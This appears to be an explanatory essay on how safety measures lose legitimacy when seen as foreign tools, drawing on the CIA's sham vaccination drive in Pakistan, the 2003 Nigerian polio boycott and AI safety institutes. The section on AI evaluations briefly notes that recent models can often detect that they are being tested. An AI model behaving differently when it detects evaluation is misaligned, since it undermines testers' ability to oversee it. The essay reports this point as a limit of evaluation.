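# How safety measures lose legitimacy when they are seen as tools of a foreign power

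## What it means for a safety measure to be seen as a foreign tool

A safety measure is seen as a foreign tool when people believe it serves the interests of a foreign state instead of its stated purpose of protecting people from harm. Many vaccination campaigns, disease monitoring programs and tests of artificial intelligence (AI) models come from abroad or run on foreign money and expertise, and people sometimes reject them because they distrust the government behind them. In 2003 the political and religious leaders of three states in northern Nigeria told parents to refuse the polio vaccine. One opponent, a physician who headed a prominent Muslim council, blamed "evildoers from America and their Western allies" for tainting it, as Jegede recounts in *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (2007). A parent who believes the vaccine serves a foreign state will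 refuse it whether or not the belief is true.

The problem now extends to AI. Several governments run offices that test advanced AI models, including models from rival countries, and finding a rival's model dangerous may also help the testing country's own industry.

### Legitimacy, credibility and accuracy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses in which political theorists use the word "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, meaning the right to issue rules and try to secure compliance with them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. For example, a health agency may have every right to run a campaign even though nobody in the district believes it does.

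Boycotts follow from what people believe, so the sociological sense of legitimacy explains them better than the normative sense. In the sociological sense, a safety measure is legitimate if the people it affects believe that the body behind it has the right to set the rule or pass the judgement, and that it acts for its stated purpose. Whether they are right to believe this is the normative question, which needs a separate answer in each case.

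Buchanan and Keohane also explain why this belief matters so much. Someone who accepts an institution's authority has what they call a content-independent reason to comply, meaning one that holds whatever she thinks of the particular rule. A club member, for example, follows rules she agreed to without approving each one. Safety measures depend heavily on reasons of this kind. A mother at her front door cannot analyse the vaccine, so in practice she accepts or refuses the people who brought it. Once she stops trusting them, only the vaccine's merits could persuade her, and she has no way to check those.

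A government's consent does not by itself make a safety measure legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that an international body is legitimate simply because states agreed to it, since many states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. A national government may also not control how a measure is carried out. Nigeria's federal government backed the polio campaign, but Nigerian states run primary health care, and Kano's state government halted the campaign there.

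Credibility is a narrower idea, meaning how far people believe what a body reports. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a study of how scientific advice reaches decision makers in fields such as fisheries and El Niño forecasting, defines information as credible if an audience finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It defines the process behind the information as legitimate if the audience finds it unbiased and fair. Each audience judges both for itself, so the United States Congress and a group of Zimbabwean farmers may judge the same forecast differently. A report is accurate if what it states is true, whether or not anyone believes it.

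An accurate body can therefore lack both credibility and legitimacy. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, took great care with peer review and the choice of experts. Participants from developing countries still questioned it in its early years, because it included so few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. They could make that complaint even if every finding was correct. Cash and colleagues conclude that advice tends to fail when its credibility, its legitimacy or its relevance to decision-makers falls below some threshold. They do not say where the thresholds lie, so the claim is hard to test, but the Nigerian boycott fits it well. The federal government sent vaccine samples abroad for laboratory tests, and the Muslim council rejected the resulting report, saying that the committee behind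 it did not properly represent Muslims. Kano's leaders later accepted vaccine from a company in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country that they trusted.

A body that loses legitimacy usually loses credibility too. Most people cannot check a technical claim, so they judge it "by proxy", as Cash and colleagues put it, looking at who took part, the organisation's record, and whether interests seem to have decided the result.

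### How suspicion starts

People come to see a safety measure as a foreign tool because it has actually been misused, because its sponsor has an evident interest in it, or because a rival or local politician spreads the accusation.

Real misuse is the simplest case. The CIA, for example, ran a sham vaccination drive in Pakistan during its search for Osama bin Laden. Buchanan and Keohane propose a test for such cases, which they call institutional integrity. Under this test, an institution's legitimacy is in serious doubt when its conduct departs egregiously from its own procedures or declared goals. Their main example is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and the findings raised questions about the Security Council and the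 UN secretariat as well as the programme. People who have learned of one abuse have some reason to doubt the next measure from the same source, even when nobody has misused that one.

People can see a safety measure as a foreign tool because the power behind it has an evident interest, even if that power has done nothing wrong. Buchanan and Keohane cite work by the political scientist Randall Stone showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. They add that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, and must act in line with their interests where those donors agree. A poor country can distrust the Bank for that reason without evidence that any decision was rigged. American leaders have made their interest in AI public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects statements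 in which they describe the technology as a contest between nations. Vice President JD Vance warned a 2025 Paris summit about hostile adversaries turning AI into a weapon, and Sam Altman, who heads the company OpenAI, has said that the United States must lead. When a US agency reports that a Chinese model is unsafe, a reader in Jakarta therefore has reason to doubt the finding even if the test was sound.

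Even a treaty body can face this kind of doubt because of its members. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the legitimacy of international nuclear inspections as adequate overall, but adds that uneven enforcement erodes their perceived neutrality and that their claim to legitimacy weakens when the results enter political processes dominated by the great powers. Inspections can therefore come under suspicion because of how others use the results, even if the inspectors measured everything correctly.

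People who spread these accusations often have their own interests at stake. In 2003 the opposition party that governed Kano was challenging that year's presidential election result in court, and the vaccination campaign belonged to the federal government it was trying to unseat. Cash and colleagues note that people tend to judge information credible when others already do. Doubt presumably spreads the same way, so politicians with such a stake need little evidence.

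Nigeria's case combined all of these. In 1996 the American drug company Pfizer had tested an antibiotic on sick children in Kano, in a trial that a government panel later called illegal, according to a leaked copy of its report. The war in Iraq had convinced many people that America was fighting Muslims. Opposition politicians and clerics then connected these things to the polio drops. The rumour was so hard to answer because the drug trial was a real grievance, though it concerned a different product. Laboratory proof that the vaccine contained no HIV could not resolve that grievance.

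### Why a true finding may go unbelieved

People who discount a foreign tester's verdict need not be irrational. An example with invented numbers, chosen only for illustration, shows why.

A reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is unsafe. A neutral tester flags 90% of unsafe products as unsafe and mistakenly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 products like this one, 30 are unsafe and 70 are safe, so the tester flags 27 unsafe products and 7 safe ones. Since 27 of the 34 flagged products are unsafe, a reader who learns that the tester flagged this product should raise their estimate from 30% to about 79%.

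Suppose a tester gains from a bad result, perhaps because the product competes with one from the tester's own country. This tester also says "unsafe" for 90% of unsafe products, but says it for 70% of safe ones as well. Out of the same 100 products, the tester flags 27 unsafe ones and 49 safe ones, so only about 36% of the flagged products are unsafe. The same verdict from this tester therefore raises the reader's estimate that a product is unsafe only from 30% to about 36%.

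The strength of a verdict depends on how much more often the tester gives it when it is true than when it is false. The interested tester calls 90% of unsafe products "unsafe", but also 70% of safe ones, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. The same tester calls 30% of safe products "safe" and 10% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 3 to 1. So the tester's "safe" verdict, which goes against its interest, is stronger evidence than its "unsafe" verdict.

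| Tester and verdict | Strength of the evidence | Reader's new estimate that the product is unsafe (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, "unsafe" | 9 to 1 for unsafe | 79% |
| Neutral, "safe" | 9 to 1 for safe | 4.5% |
| Interested, "unsafe" | 1.3 to 1 for unsafe | 36% |
| Interested, "safe" | 3 to 1 for safe | 12.5% |

The interested tester catches unsafe products as well as the neutral one does, so a reader can do the sum correctly and still discount a true finding. The 70% false alarm rate is itself the reader's opinion of the tester, which may be wrong. Suppose the tester is scrupulous and the real rate is 10%. A reader who believes the 70% figure will still put the chance that the product is unsafe at 36%, while a reader who trusts the tester will put it at 79%. A false belief that a measure is a foreign tool can therefore lead a reader to discount a good test as much as a true belief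 would. If the reader thinks the tester would condemn 90% of safe products as well as 90% of unsafe ones, the verdict carries no information and the estimate stays at 30%.

Agreement from a second tester raises a reader's confidence much more if that tester is neutral. A neutral tester's agreement raises it from 36% to 83%, while agreement from a tester with the same interest as the first raises it to about 41%, assuming the two make their mistakes independently.

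Political scientists have extended the point about verdicts against interest. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, builds on a model of political advice from Calvert's *The value of biased information* (1985) and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can tell a leader something that a neutral adviser cannot. In the table above, the neutral tester's "safe" is still stronger evidence, at 9 to 1. Myers's claim holds only if the adviser's bias also makes them very reluctant to give a contrary verdict. If the interested tester cleared only 2% of unsafe products instead of 10%, its "safe" would be stronger, at 15 to 1.

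There is some evidence that people reason like this. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) studied newspaper endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, using daily surveys that covered about 32,000 newspaper readers. It estimated each paper's leaning from its owners and its readers' preferences, then compared how readers of the same paper meant to vote before and after it endorsed a candidate. The *New York Times*, which had an estimated 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat, moved an estimated less than 1% of its readers when it did so in 2000. Surprising endorsements from the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* moved an estimated 3% or so. The effects are small, and when the two elections were estimated separately, only the 2004 effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. American voters also know their local paper far better than a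 Nigerian parent knows a foreign laboratory, so the study supports the general pattern of discounting but doesn't show how large the discount would be across a border.

Secrecy makes the discount worse. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information from outsiders to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer assumes the worst, and so will many readers of a test report that comes without its data or methods.

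### AI institutes, evaluations, content rules and open-weight models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. British ministers set one up in November 2023 without legislation, and it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name that June, and the American mandate has changed too. Rost rates the British institute's legitimacy as "strained", citing its lack of a statute and its shifting mandate. This is one analyst's normative judgement of whether the institute justifies its decisions in terms people could reasonably accept, and it doesn't show what people in other countries actually believe.

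These institutes mainly evaluate AI models, using structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how easily its safeguards fail. Testers may give the model a standard series of tasks, or act as attackers and try to persuade it to give dangerous help. Rost points out a limit that nuclear inspectors do not face. An inspector can count centrifuges, but an evaluation can show only that a model has some ability, not that it lacks one, and recent models can often detect that they are being tested. A "safe" verdict on an AI model is therefore weaker than the table suggests, since nobody knows what share of dangerous models would pass.

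*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the testers can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the model's developer or from whoever supplies their computers and other resources. A government institute could be independent of the developer in this sense and still look like a foreign tool, because people in other countries fear the influence of the state that employs the testers. The paper states that its framework does not cover legitimacy.

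A content rule is a law, order or standard on what an AI system or online platform may or must say, show, label or remove. Some content rules forbid certain material, and others require labels on machine-generated images. Content rules arouse suspicion more easily than evaluations do, because a rule about acceptable speech rests on a value judgement, which doubters in other countries can't check by repeating a measurement.

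An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the hardware can run and test it, including a government to which the developer would never have given access. This matters because competing governments are unlikely to grant each other deep access, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes. Publication also lets a third country repeat a test whose result it doubts. Hardware remains an obstacle, however. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power.

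## Pakistan: the CIA's sham vaccination drive

In 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. A British newspaper exposed the drive that July. The Pakistani Taliban had long told parents that vaccines were a Western plot, and could now cite the CIA's drive as evidence. Vaccination fell most in districts where Islamist parties were strong. Polio still paralyses children in Pakistan fifteen years later, although the sham drive is only one of the reasons.

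### The operation in Abbottabad

In the summer of 2010 the CIA received intelligence that bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad. A raid would mean sending troops into the territory of an important partner, so the agency wanted proof first. According to *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann 2021), it planned to collect DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston that year. A match would have shown that the children were his relatives.

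Vaccination offered the CIA a way into the compound because polio vaccinators had already gone inside to give children drops, as the agency had learned, according to press reports retold in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fallout from Using DNA to Identify Osama bin Laden*. The agency recruited a senior Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers and put up posters. In March 2011 his team began giving hepatitis B vaccine in a poor neighbourhood to make the drive look authentic, and a few weeks later it moved to Bilal Town, the rich suburb where the compound stood. Pakistan's health authorities had not agreed to the drive and did not know about it. The health workers did not know its purpose either, so they would have unknowingly misled any mother who asked about it. The vaccine itself was safe, as far as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann know.

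The ruse probably failed. Schone (2011) reported in *CIA Ran Fake Vaccine Program to Target Osama Bin Laden* that an American official told the *New York Times* the doctor got into the compound but obtained no DNA from the family and never saw bin Laden. In other accounts, a nurse got in, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann consider it unclear whether anyone obtained samples. US special forces raided the compound in May 2011 and killed bin Laden.

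The *Guardian* published the story on 11 July 2011, attributing it to Pakistani and US officials and local residents. The article's opening, reproduced in SEJ's *Fallout*, reported that Pakistan's intelligence service had already arrested Afridi. The CIA declined to comment, but in January 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, publicly confirmed that Afridi had worked with the agency. This made the story very hard to dismiss, since an American defence secretary had no reason to invent it. Four months later Pakistan sentenced Afridi to 33 years in prison for conspiracy against the state.

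### How the Taliban used the disclosure

The Taliban's campaign against vaccines began in the early 2000s. Maulana Fazlullah, one of its leaders, told his radio listeners that the polio campaign was a Jewish and Christian conspiracy to make Muslims impotent. Islamist groups also claimed that vaccines contained pig fat, or that Islam forbids taking medicine before one is ill. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest the motive was political, because people who distrust the state's services come to rely more on groups outside the state.

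The disclosure confirmed only one of these stories, that a vaccinator might be a spy, and did nothing to support the claim about sterilisation. The economists argue that the other claims probably gained credibility anyway. This is plausible, because a father who had dismissed the warnings as inventions now knew that the Taliban had been right about something that sounded just as far-fetched.

In June 2012 a Taliban fatwa, or religious edict, warned that "polio agents could also be spies" and cited Afridi as proof. Taliban leaders banned vaccination drives, mainly in the tribal areas along the Afghan border. In July Laurie Garrett of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that the ruse had put at least 300,000 children in Pakistan and Afghanistan in danger of polio, according to KFF's *Blog Examines Potential Repercussions Of CIA's Fake Vaccination Campaign In Pakistan*.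 Gunmen had just shot and wounded two people in a World Health Organization (WHO) vaccination convoy.

Militants also began killing vaccinators that month, in Karachi. In December 2012 they attacked in several districts during a national drive. They killed a handful of health workers in Karachi, including a teenage girl, and the authorities suspended the drive, as Newswise's *White House Responds to Public Health Deans* recounts. By early 2015 about seventy health workers had been killed. The Taliban had promised in April 2013 not to interfere with polio drives as long as nobody used them for espionage and the vaccine complied with Islamic law, but fighting between the Taliban, the government and the United States continued to disrupt vaccination, mostly in the tribal areas.

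Pakistan's own immunisation programme suffered most of this damage, though the CIA had bypassed it. The programme is funded by the federal government and organises the drives that reach most Pakistani children. It had not departed from its own goals, so it would pass Buchanan and Keohane's test of institutional integrity, but parents had no reliable way to tell its vaccinators from Afridi's.

### Measuring the effect on vaccination

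Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann wanted to know how many parents stopped vaccinating their children because of these events. They could not find out just by comparing children born before and after July 2011, because something else, such as a budget cut, could also have lowered vaccination. Comparing districts alone would not work either, because those that favour Islamist parties may always have vaccinated fewer children.

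Their method, called difference-in-differences, combines the two comparisons. It measures how much vaccination changed in each district between older and younger children, and then compares those changes across districts. A simple example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic:

| District | Vaccinated, born before the disclosure | Vaccinated, born after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low support for Islamist parties | 50% | 52% | +2 points |
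| High support for Islamist parties | 40% | 34% | −6 points |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 8 percentage points. Subtracting one change from the other removes the initial 10-point gap and anything that affected both districts equally. The method assumes that vaccination rates in the two districts would have changed by the same amount without the disclosure.

The real calculation has many districts and treats support as a matter of degree. In simplified form, the economists fitted this equation to the records of individual children:

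*chance of vaccination = β × (born after the disclosure × Islamist support) + district effect + birth-month effect + age effect + other controls*

"Born after the disclosure" is 1 if true and 0 if not. Support is measured in standard deviations, which reflect how widely districts differ from the average. A negative β means vaccination fell more, or rose less, where Islamist parties were stronger.

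The data came from a household survey by Pakistan's Bureau of Statistics and covered 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012 who were no more than two years old at the interview. They lived in 115 districts that hold 97% of the population. The economists measured Islamist support by the 2008 vote share of the MMA, a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. The coalition won 3% of the national vote but more than 20% in some districts. It controlled no local government after that election, so its health policies can't explain the result.

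Each child's date of birth determined their exposure to the news. Most children who receive the polio vaccine, or the DPT vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, get the first dose within three months of birth. Parents of children born after July 2011 therefore decided whether to vaccinate after the story broke, while most parents of children born before March 2011 had already decided. The main comparison leaves out children born in between. For the measles vaccine, first due at nine months, it leaves out children born from July 2010 to June 2011.

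| First dose | Children with the dose on their vaccination card | Fall for each standard deviation of Islamist support | Fall relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points | 14% |
| DPT | 45.3% | 5.4 points | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points | 19% |
| All three | 24.9% | 5.7 points | 23% |

All four estimates are statistically significant at the 1% level. For the single vaccines, the working paper reports a fall of 12 to 20% per standard deviation of Islamist support. The published article, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), expresses the same estimates as a fall of 23 to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of support, relative to districts at the 10th. This range is about twice as large because the two percentiles are about two standard deviations apart. For polio, the fall between the two percentiles is roughly 11 percentage points. The conversion assumes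 that each extra step in support lowers vaccination by the same amount.

Both ranges describe how much worse strongly Islamist districts did than others, not how much vaccination fell across Pakistan. An earlier version of the study, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2017, revised 2018), gave a different estimate, a fall of 9 to 13% per standard deviation. It also estimated the "persuasion rate", roughly the share of people open to a message who act on it, at 24 to 27%, compared with a median of 8% in a review of persuasion studies.

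Vaccination fell more among girls than boys. Each standard deviation increase in Islamist support was associated with a fall in first polio doses of 4.5 points among boys and 7.3 among girls. The gap between boys and girls was similar for DPT, but smaller and not statistically significant for measles. The rumour held that the vaccine would sterilise girls in particular, so a larger fall among girls would be expected if parents believed it.

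Parents also turned away from doctors more generally. Among families with a sick child, the share consulting formal medical services fell by 6 percentage points per standard deviation, from an average of 92%. Mothers became more likely to give birth with a traditional attendant.

Polio cases also seem to have increased. One standard deviation more Islamist support was associated with 0.83 more cases per district per year after the disclosure, when the average was 0.89. This evidence is weaker because it covers only 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014. The killing of vaccinators was well under way by 2014, so violence may account for some of the extra cases. The economists also estimated that each additional percentage point of vaccination prevents almost half a case per district per year. They assumed that Islamist support affected polio only through vaccination rates, which is hard to accept for a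 period that includes the killings.

### Disclosure, propaganda, violence and access

The evidence for the parallel-trends assumption is decent. Among children born before the disclosure, vaccination trends in high-support and low-support districts did not differ significantly. Controlling for local economic conditions or mothers' access to health care made little difference. Controlling for mothers' schooling changed the polio estimate the most, reducing it from 5.8 points to 4.4, but the estimate remained statistically significant.

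Vaccination might have fallen because vaccinators stopped visiting hostile districts, and not because parents distrusted them. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann checked government records of polio drives from 2008 to 2013 and found that the number and scope of drives did not change differently across districts. Controlling for the drives raised the polio estimate slightly, to between 6.0 and 6.2 points. The records cover the drives held and the children targeted, but not how many homes the teams visited. The result for girls is some evidence against skipped visits, because a team that skipped a village would have missed boys and girls alike.

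The economists argue that violence can't explain the result, since the attacks on vaccinators began in July 2012 and their sample ends with children born that month. This argument works well for polio and DPT, because most children who get those vaccines receive them in their first three months. It is weaker for measles, because a child born in November 2011 was due that vaccine in August 2012, after the killings had started. The estimate for Islamist support did not change when the economists also accounted for the number of clashes involving the Taliban. Clashes do predict lower vaccination when Islamist support is left out, which suggests that the two overlap.

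It is much harder to separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the propaganda, because the Taliban stepped up their campaign as soon as they had the story. Comparisons using a 2013 survey of 7,648 people show that vaccination fell more in districts where more people got their news from religious leaders, relatives and other informal sources, and where more people both relied on religious leaders and supported the Taliban. This suggests that the Taliban's retelling mattered more than the newspaper reports. Pakistan's mainstream media covered the ruse well and generally supported vaccines, so if the news alone had done the damage, vaccination should have fallen most where people followed those media. The economists acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive, because the survey took place after the events and the ruse may itself have changed what people read and whom they trusted.

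The estimate therefore measures the combined effect of the disclosure and the Taliban campaign that exploited it. Nobody can observe how well that campaign would have worked without the disclosure, or how widely the news would have spread if the Taliban had not used it.

The bin Laden raid could also account for some of the fall in vaccination. It took place in May 2011, two months before the disclosure and within the period that the polio and DPT comparisons leave out, so every child in the "exposed" group was born after both the raid and the *Guardian* article. Anger at an American attack on Pakistani soil could have been strongest in the same Islamist-leaning districts, and the method would attribute its effect to the vaccine ruse. The larger fall among girls fits the sterilisation rumour better than general anger, but it doesn't rule out the raid.

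The method also can't detect a loss of trust that was equal everywhere, because it only compares districts with one another. In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination looked much the same before and after the disclosure, so any such loss was probably small.

Another weakness is that the economists counted a dose only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card, because many parents over-report. A child who received polio drops on the doorstep but had no record of them on a card therefore counts as unvaccinated. Only 3.6% of parents told interviewers that their child had not had the polio vaccine, and the share was lower in the later survey. The economists found that parents were no less likely to hold a card after the disclosure, so lost or hidden cards are unlikely to have produced the result. Still, the 42% in the table is the share of children with a recorded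 dose, and the share who received one may be much higher.

The sample also leaves out the tribal areas, where the Taliban imposed their bans and carried out many of the attacks. The effect there was probably worse than anywhere in the data, though violence and blocked access would have caused much of it.

The gap shrank for children born after mid-2012, around the time vaccinators began involving local religious leaders and carrying books and videos of fatwas declaring vaccines safe and compatible with Islam. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann offer this as one possible reason and call for more research. They contrast the apparent recovery with studies of the Tuskegee experiment, in which American researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, and of French colonial medicine in Central Africa, where the harm to demand for health care lasted for generations.

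### Washington's reply

An alliance of 200 American aid groups wrote to the head of the CIA to protest against the ruse, which it linked to Pakistan's polio crisis, as reported in KFF's *InterAction Sends Letter To CIA Head Protesting Use Of Vaccination Plot*. On 6 January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to President Obama. They accepted that security policy may cause some collateral damage, but argued that the sham campaign went beyond what an open society should allow. They asked him to assure the public that it would not happen again, and recalled that Sargent Shriver, as director of the Peace Corps, had asked President Kennedy for a similar promise to keep spies out of the programme.

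The White House answered sixteen months later, on 16 May 2014. Lisa Monaco, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, wrote that the CIA's director, John Brennan, had ordered the agency in August 2013 to make no operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers. The agency would also not seek or exploit DNA collected through such programmes. The policy applied worldwide, to both Americans and foreigners. Michael Klag, the dean of public health at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed it and said the deans knew of no earlier CIA policy to protect health workers.

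The CIA (2014) defended itself in a statement emailed to the *New York Times*. The agency pointed out that militants in Pakistan had attacked aid workers for years before the bin Laden raid or any report of a CIA vaccination drive. It added that myths about sterility and HIV also hold vaccination back, and that the CIA can do little about them. The spokesperson wrote that the agency had published its policy to dispel "one canard" that militants used to justify attacks.

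The CIA's argument is partly fair, since the Taliban did not need the agency to make them violent or hostile to vaccines. But its statement is about aid workers in general, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann date the first attack in the campaign against vaccinators to July 2012, a year after the disclosure. The timing does not prove that the ruse caused those attacks, but the CIA's argument does not rule that out. "Canard" was also an odd word for the idea that Western spies use vaccination drives, since the CIA had run one. The news site Common Dreams (2014) pointed out that neither the agency nor the White House apologised.

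The pledge was also narrower than the deans' principle that no public health programme should serve as cover for covert operations. As worded, the pledge would not rule out a sham malaria clinic. The policy was not public for its first nine months, so it could not reassure anyone during that time. Outsiders cannot check whether the CIA keeps to it, so Pakistani parents had to take the word of the agency that had run the deception.

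### Polio and attacks on vaccinators in 2025 and 2026

Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 polio cases a year in the early 1990s, according to *11th polio case of 2026 reported from K-P's Khyber district* (Khan, 2026). Cases have fallen very far since then, but they swing from year to year. The counts below for 2018 to 2025 come from WHO (2026), and the 2026 count, which runs to 4 December, comes from *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (Xinhua, 2026).

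| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 147 | 84 | 1 | 20 | 6 | 74 | 31 | 12 |

An event in 2011 can't explain why polio cases fell to one in 2021 and rose to 74 in 2024. Case counts are also a rough guide to the virus's spread, because only about one infected child in 200 shows visible symptoms. Cases more than halved between 2024 and 2025, but the number of environmental samples containing the virus barely changed. WHO counted 649 in 2024, and WHO EMRO's *WHO EMR Polio Bulletin Issue No.1434, Week 12* (2026) gives 651 for 2025. Transmission has generally declined since then, according to IANS's *Pakistan logs 12th polio case of 2026* (2026).

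Ten of the twelve cases in 2026 were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the Afghan border, four of them in Bannu district. Children there have missed their drops because security problems keep vaccinators out. Refusals still leave some children unvaccinated across the country. The last national drive of 2025 reached 44.6 million of the 45.4 million children it aimed for, and Dawn's *Decline in polio cases in Pakistan during 2025* attributes the shortfall to refusals. The shortfall was less than 2% of the target, but polio can persist in small pockets of unvaccinated children. The virus also circulates in neighbouring Afghanistan, the only other country where wild polio is endemic, and the two governments plan to synchronise their next campaigns in December 2026.

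Attacks on vaccination teams continue. In September 2026 gunmen killed two police officers guarding a team in Balochistan, according to Associated Press' *Gunmen kill 2 police officers guarding polio workers in southwestern Pakistan* (2026). In early November suspected militants abducted four polio workers in one district of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and killed two police guards in another the next day. No group immediately claimed either shooting. Militants also target police in the wider insurgency, so not every attack on a vaccination escort is about vaccines. When militants give a reason, they usually claim that the campaigns are a Western conspiracy to sterilise children, according to ABC News' *Suspected militants kill 2 police officers guarding polio workers in Pakistan* (2026). That belief was already widespread in Pakistan before the CIA recruited Afridi, and a similar rumour had helped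 drive the 2003 boycott in northern Nigeria.

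## Northern Nigeria: the polio vaccine boycott of 2003 and 2004

In August 2003 Kano, a mainly Muslim state in northern Nigeria, suspended polio vaccination after Muslim leaders claimed that the drops would sterilise girls and spread HIV. They called the campaign an American plot against Muslims. The charge was false, but the ban lasted eleven months and the virus spread from Nigeria to twenty countries. Kano's governor lifted the ban once the state had vaccine from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country, although Nigeria had already been using Indonesian vaccine for years.

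### The charge and the ban

The vaccine came through the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, which the WHO, the UN children's fund UNICEF, Rotary International and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run with national governments. The United States was its largest donor. Few children in northern Nigeria visited a clinic regularly, so the initiative relied on teams that went door to door giving oral drops.

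The controversy became public at a meeting of northern Muslim organisations on 21 July 2003, according to *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria* (Kaufmann and Feldbaum, 2009). One of the emirs, the north's traditional rulers, presented a memo on his people's fear that the campaign was meant to depopulate Muslim countries. Some senior emirs tried to dismiss it. Datti Ahmed, the Kano physician who headed the Supreme Council for Sharia, then told reporters that his council suspected the vaccine contained HIV and anti-fertility substances. He said his evidence included documents from the internet, according to *Polio Vaccines* (Yahya, 2006), an anthropological study that draws on interviews in three northern states.

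Ibrahim Shekarau, who had won Kano's governorship that April with the council's support, suspended the campaign in August. Early in 2004 he defended the ban by saying it was better to lose up to ten children to polio than to leave hundreds of thousands of girls infertile.

Accounts differ on how many states took part. Jegede names Kano, Zamfara and Kaduna, while Ghinai, Willott and colleagues (2013), in *Listening to the rumours*, add Bauchi and Niger. Records from the time largely explain the difference. CDC's *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (April 2004) lists statewide suspensions in Kano, Kaduna and Zamfara and a limited one in Niger. Kaduna dropped its ban just before a vaccination round in February 2004, when UNICEF officials also reported that Niger and Bauchi had withdrawn, according to Mail & Guardian's *Two more Nigerian states boycott polio campaign* (2004). But only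 some local government areas in Niger and one in Bauchi stayed out, according to the US Embassy in Abuja's *Nigeria* (2004), one of a series of leaked cables under that title. The best count is therefore three statewide bans and two partial refusals, although Kaduna's governor told the American ambassador that his state had never stopped vaccinating (US Embassy in Abuja, *Kaduna Governor*, 2004).

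The dates differ because Kano's vaccination campaigns stopped before its ban began. The state held its last round in April 2003, and the ban ran from August 2003 to 31 July 2004, so children there went about fifteen months without a campaign. This is probably why Yahya writes of a sixteen-month halt.

### Why people believed it

Kano had its own reason to fear American medicine. In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic, the drug company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic, trovafloxacin (Trovan), on children there. Its team enrolled 200 sick children and gave half of them Trovan and the other half ceftriaxone, the standard treatment. Five children on Trovan died, as did six on ceftriaxone, so the deaths alone do not show that the new drug was worse. Families said that Pfizer had not obtained their informed consent, and the *Washington Post* alleged that the team kept at least one girl on Trovan although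 she was not improving. Survivors suffered paralysis and brain damage, which Pfizer blamed on the meningitis. The company maintained that it had never put a patient's health at risk. In 2009 it settled with Kano State for $75 million without admitting wrongdoing.

According to Ghinai and colleagues, Trovan returned to the news in April 2003, when a court case against Pfizer began. Ahmed cited the drug trial when he called for the polio campaign to stop. A year later, in a statement Jegede quotes, he added that the federal health ministry and UN agencies had approved the trial. The same ministry and agencies were now vouching for the polio vaccine, so anyone who believed him had reason to doubt their assurances.

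The wars that followed the attacks of September 2001 made an American plot easier to imagine. The United States had invaded Iraq months before the ban, and many people in Kano saw the invasion as a war on Muslims.

The fear of sterilisation predated the boycott and was partly domestic in origin. In the 1980s, Nigeria's military government adopted a policy of no more than four children per woman, and some Nigerians came to see vaccination as a covert way to enforce it. Jegede found reports of the same belief in southern communities, which did not join the boycott.

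Free polio drops looked odd in a place where parents struggled to get basic medicines. The *Baltimore Sun* compared them to a stranger going door to door in America handing out $100 bills. In the north-west, the zone that includes Kano, only about 4% of children had received a full course of routine vaccines. Ahmed asked why sincere donors did not first tackle diseases that killed more children. The Communication Initiative's *Roots of Polio Vaccine Suspicion* summarises a 2013 news report in which an elderly Kano resident thought that the white man never gave anything for free. She still connected the drops with cigarette packets from the 1950s. People there recalled that the packets came with money inside, and that the money shrank as smokers became addicted.

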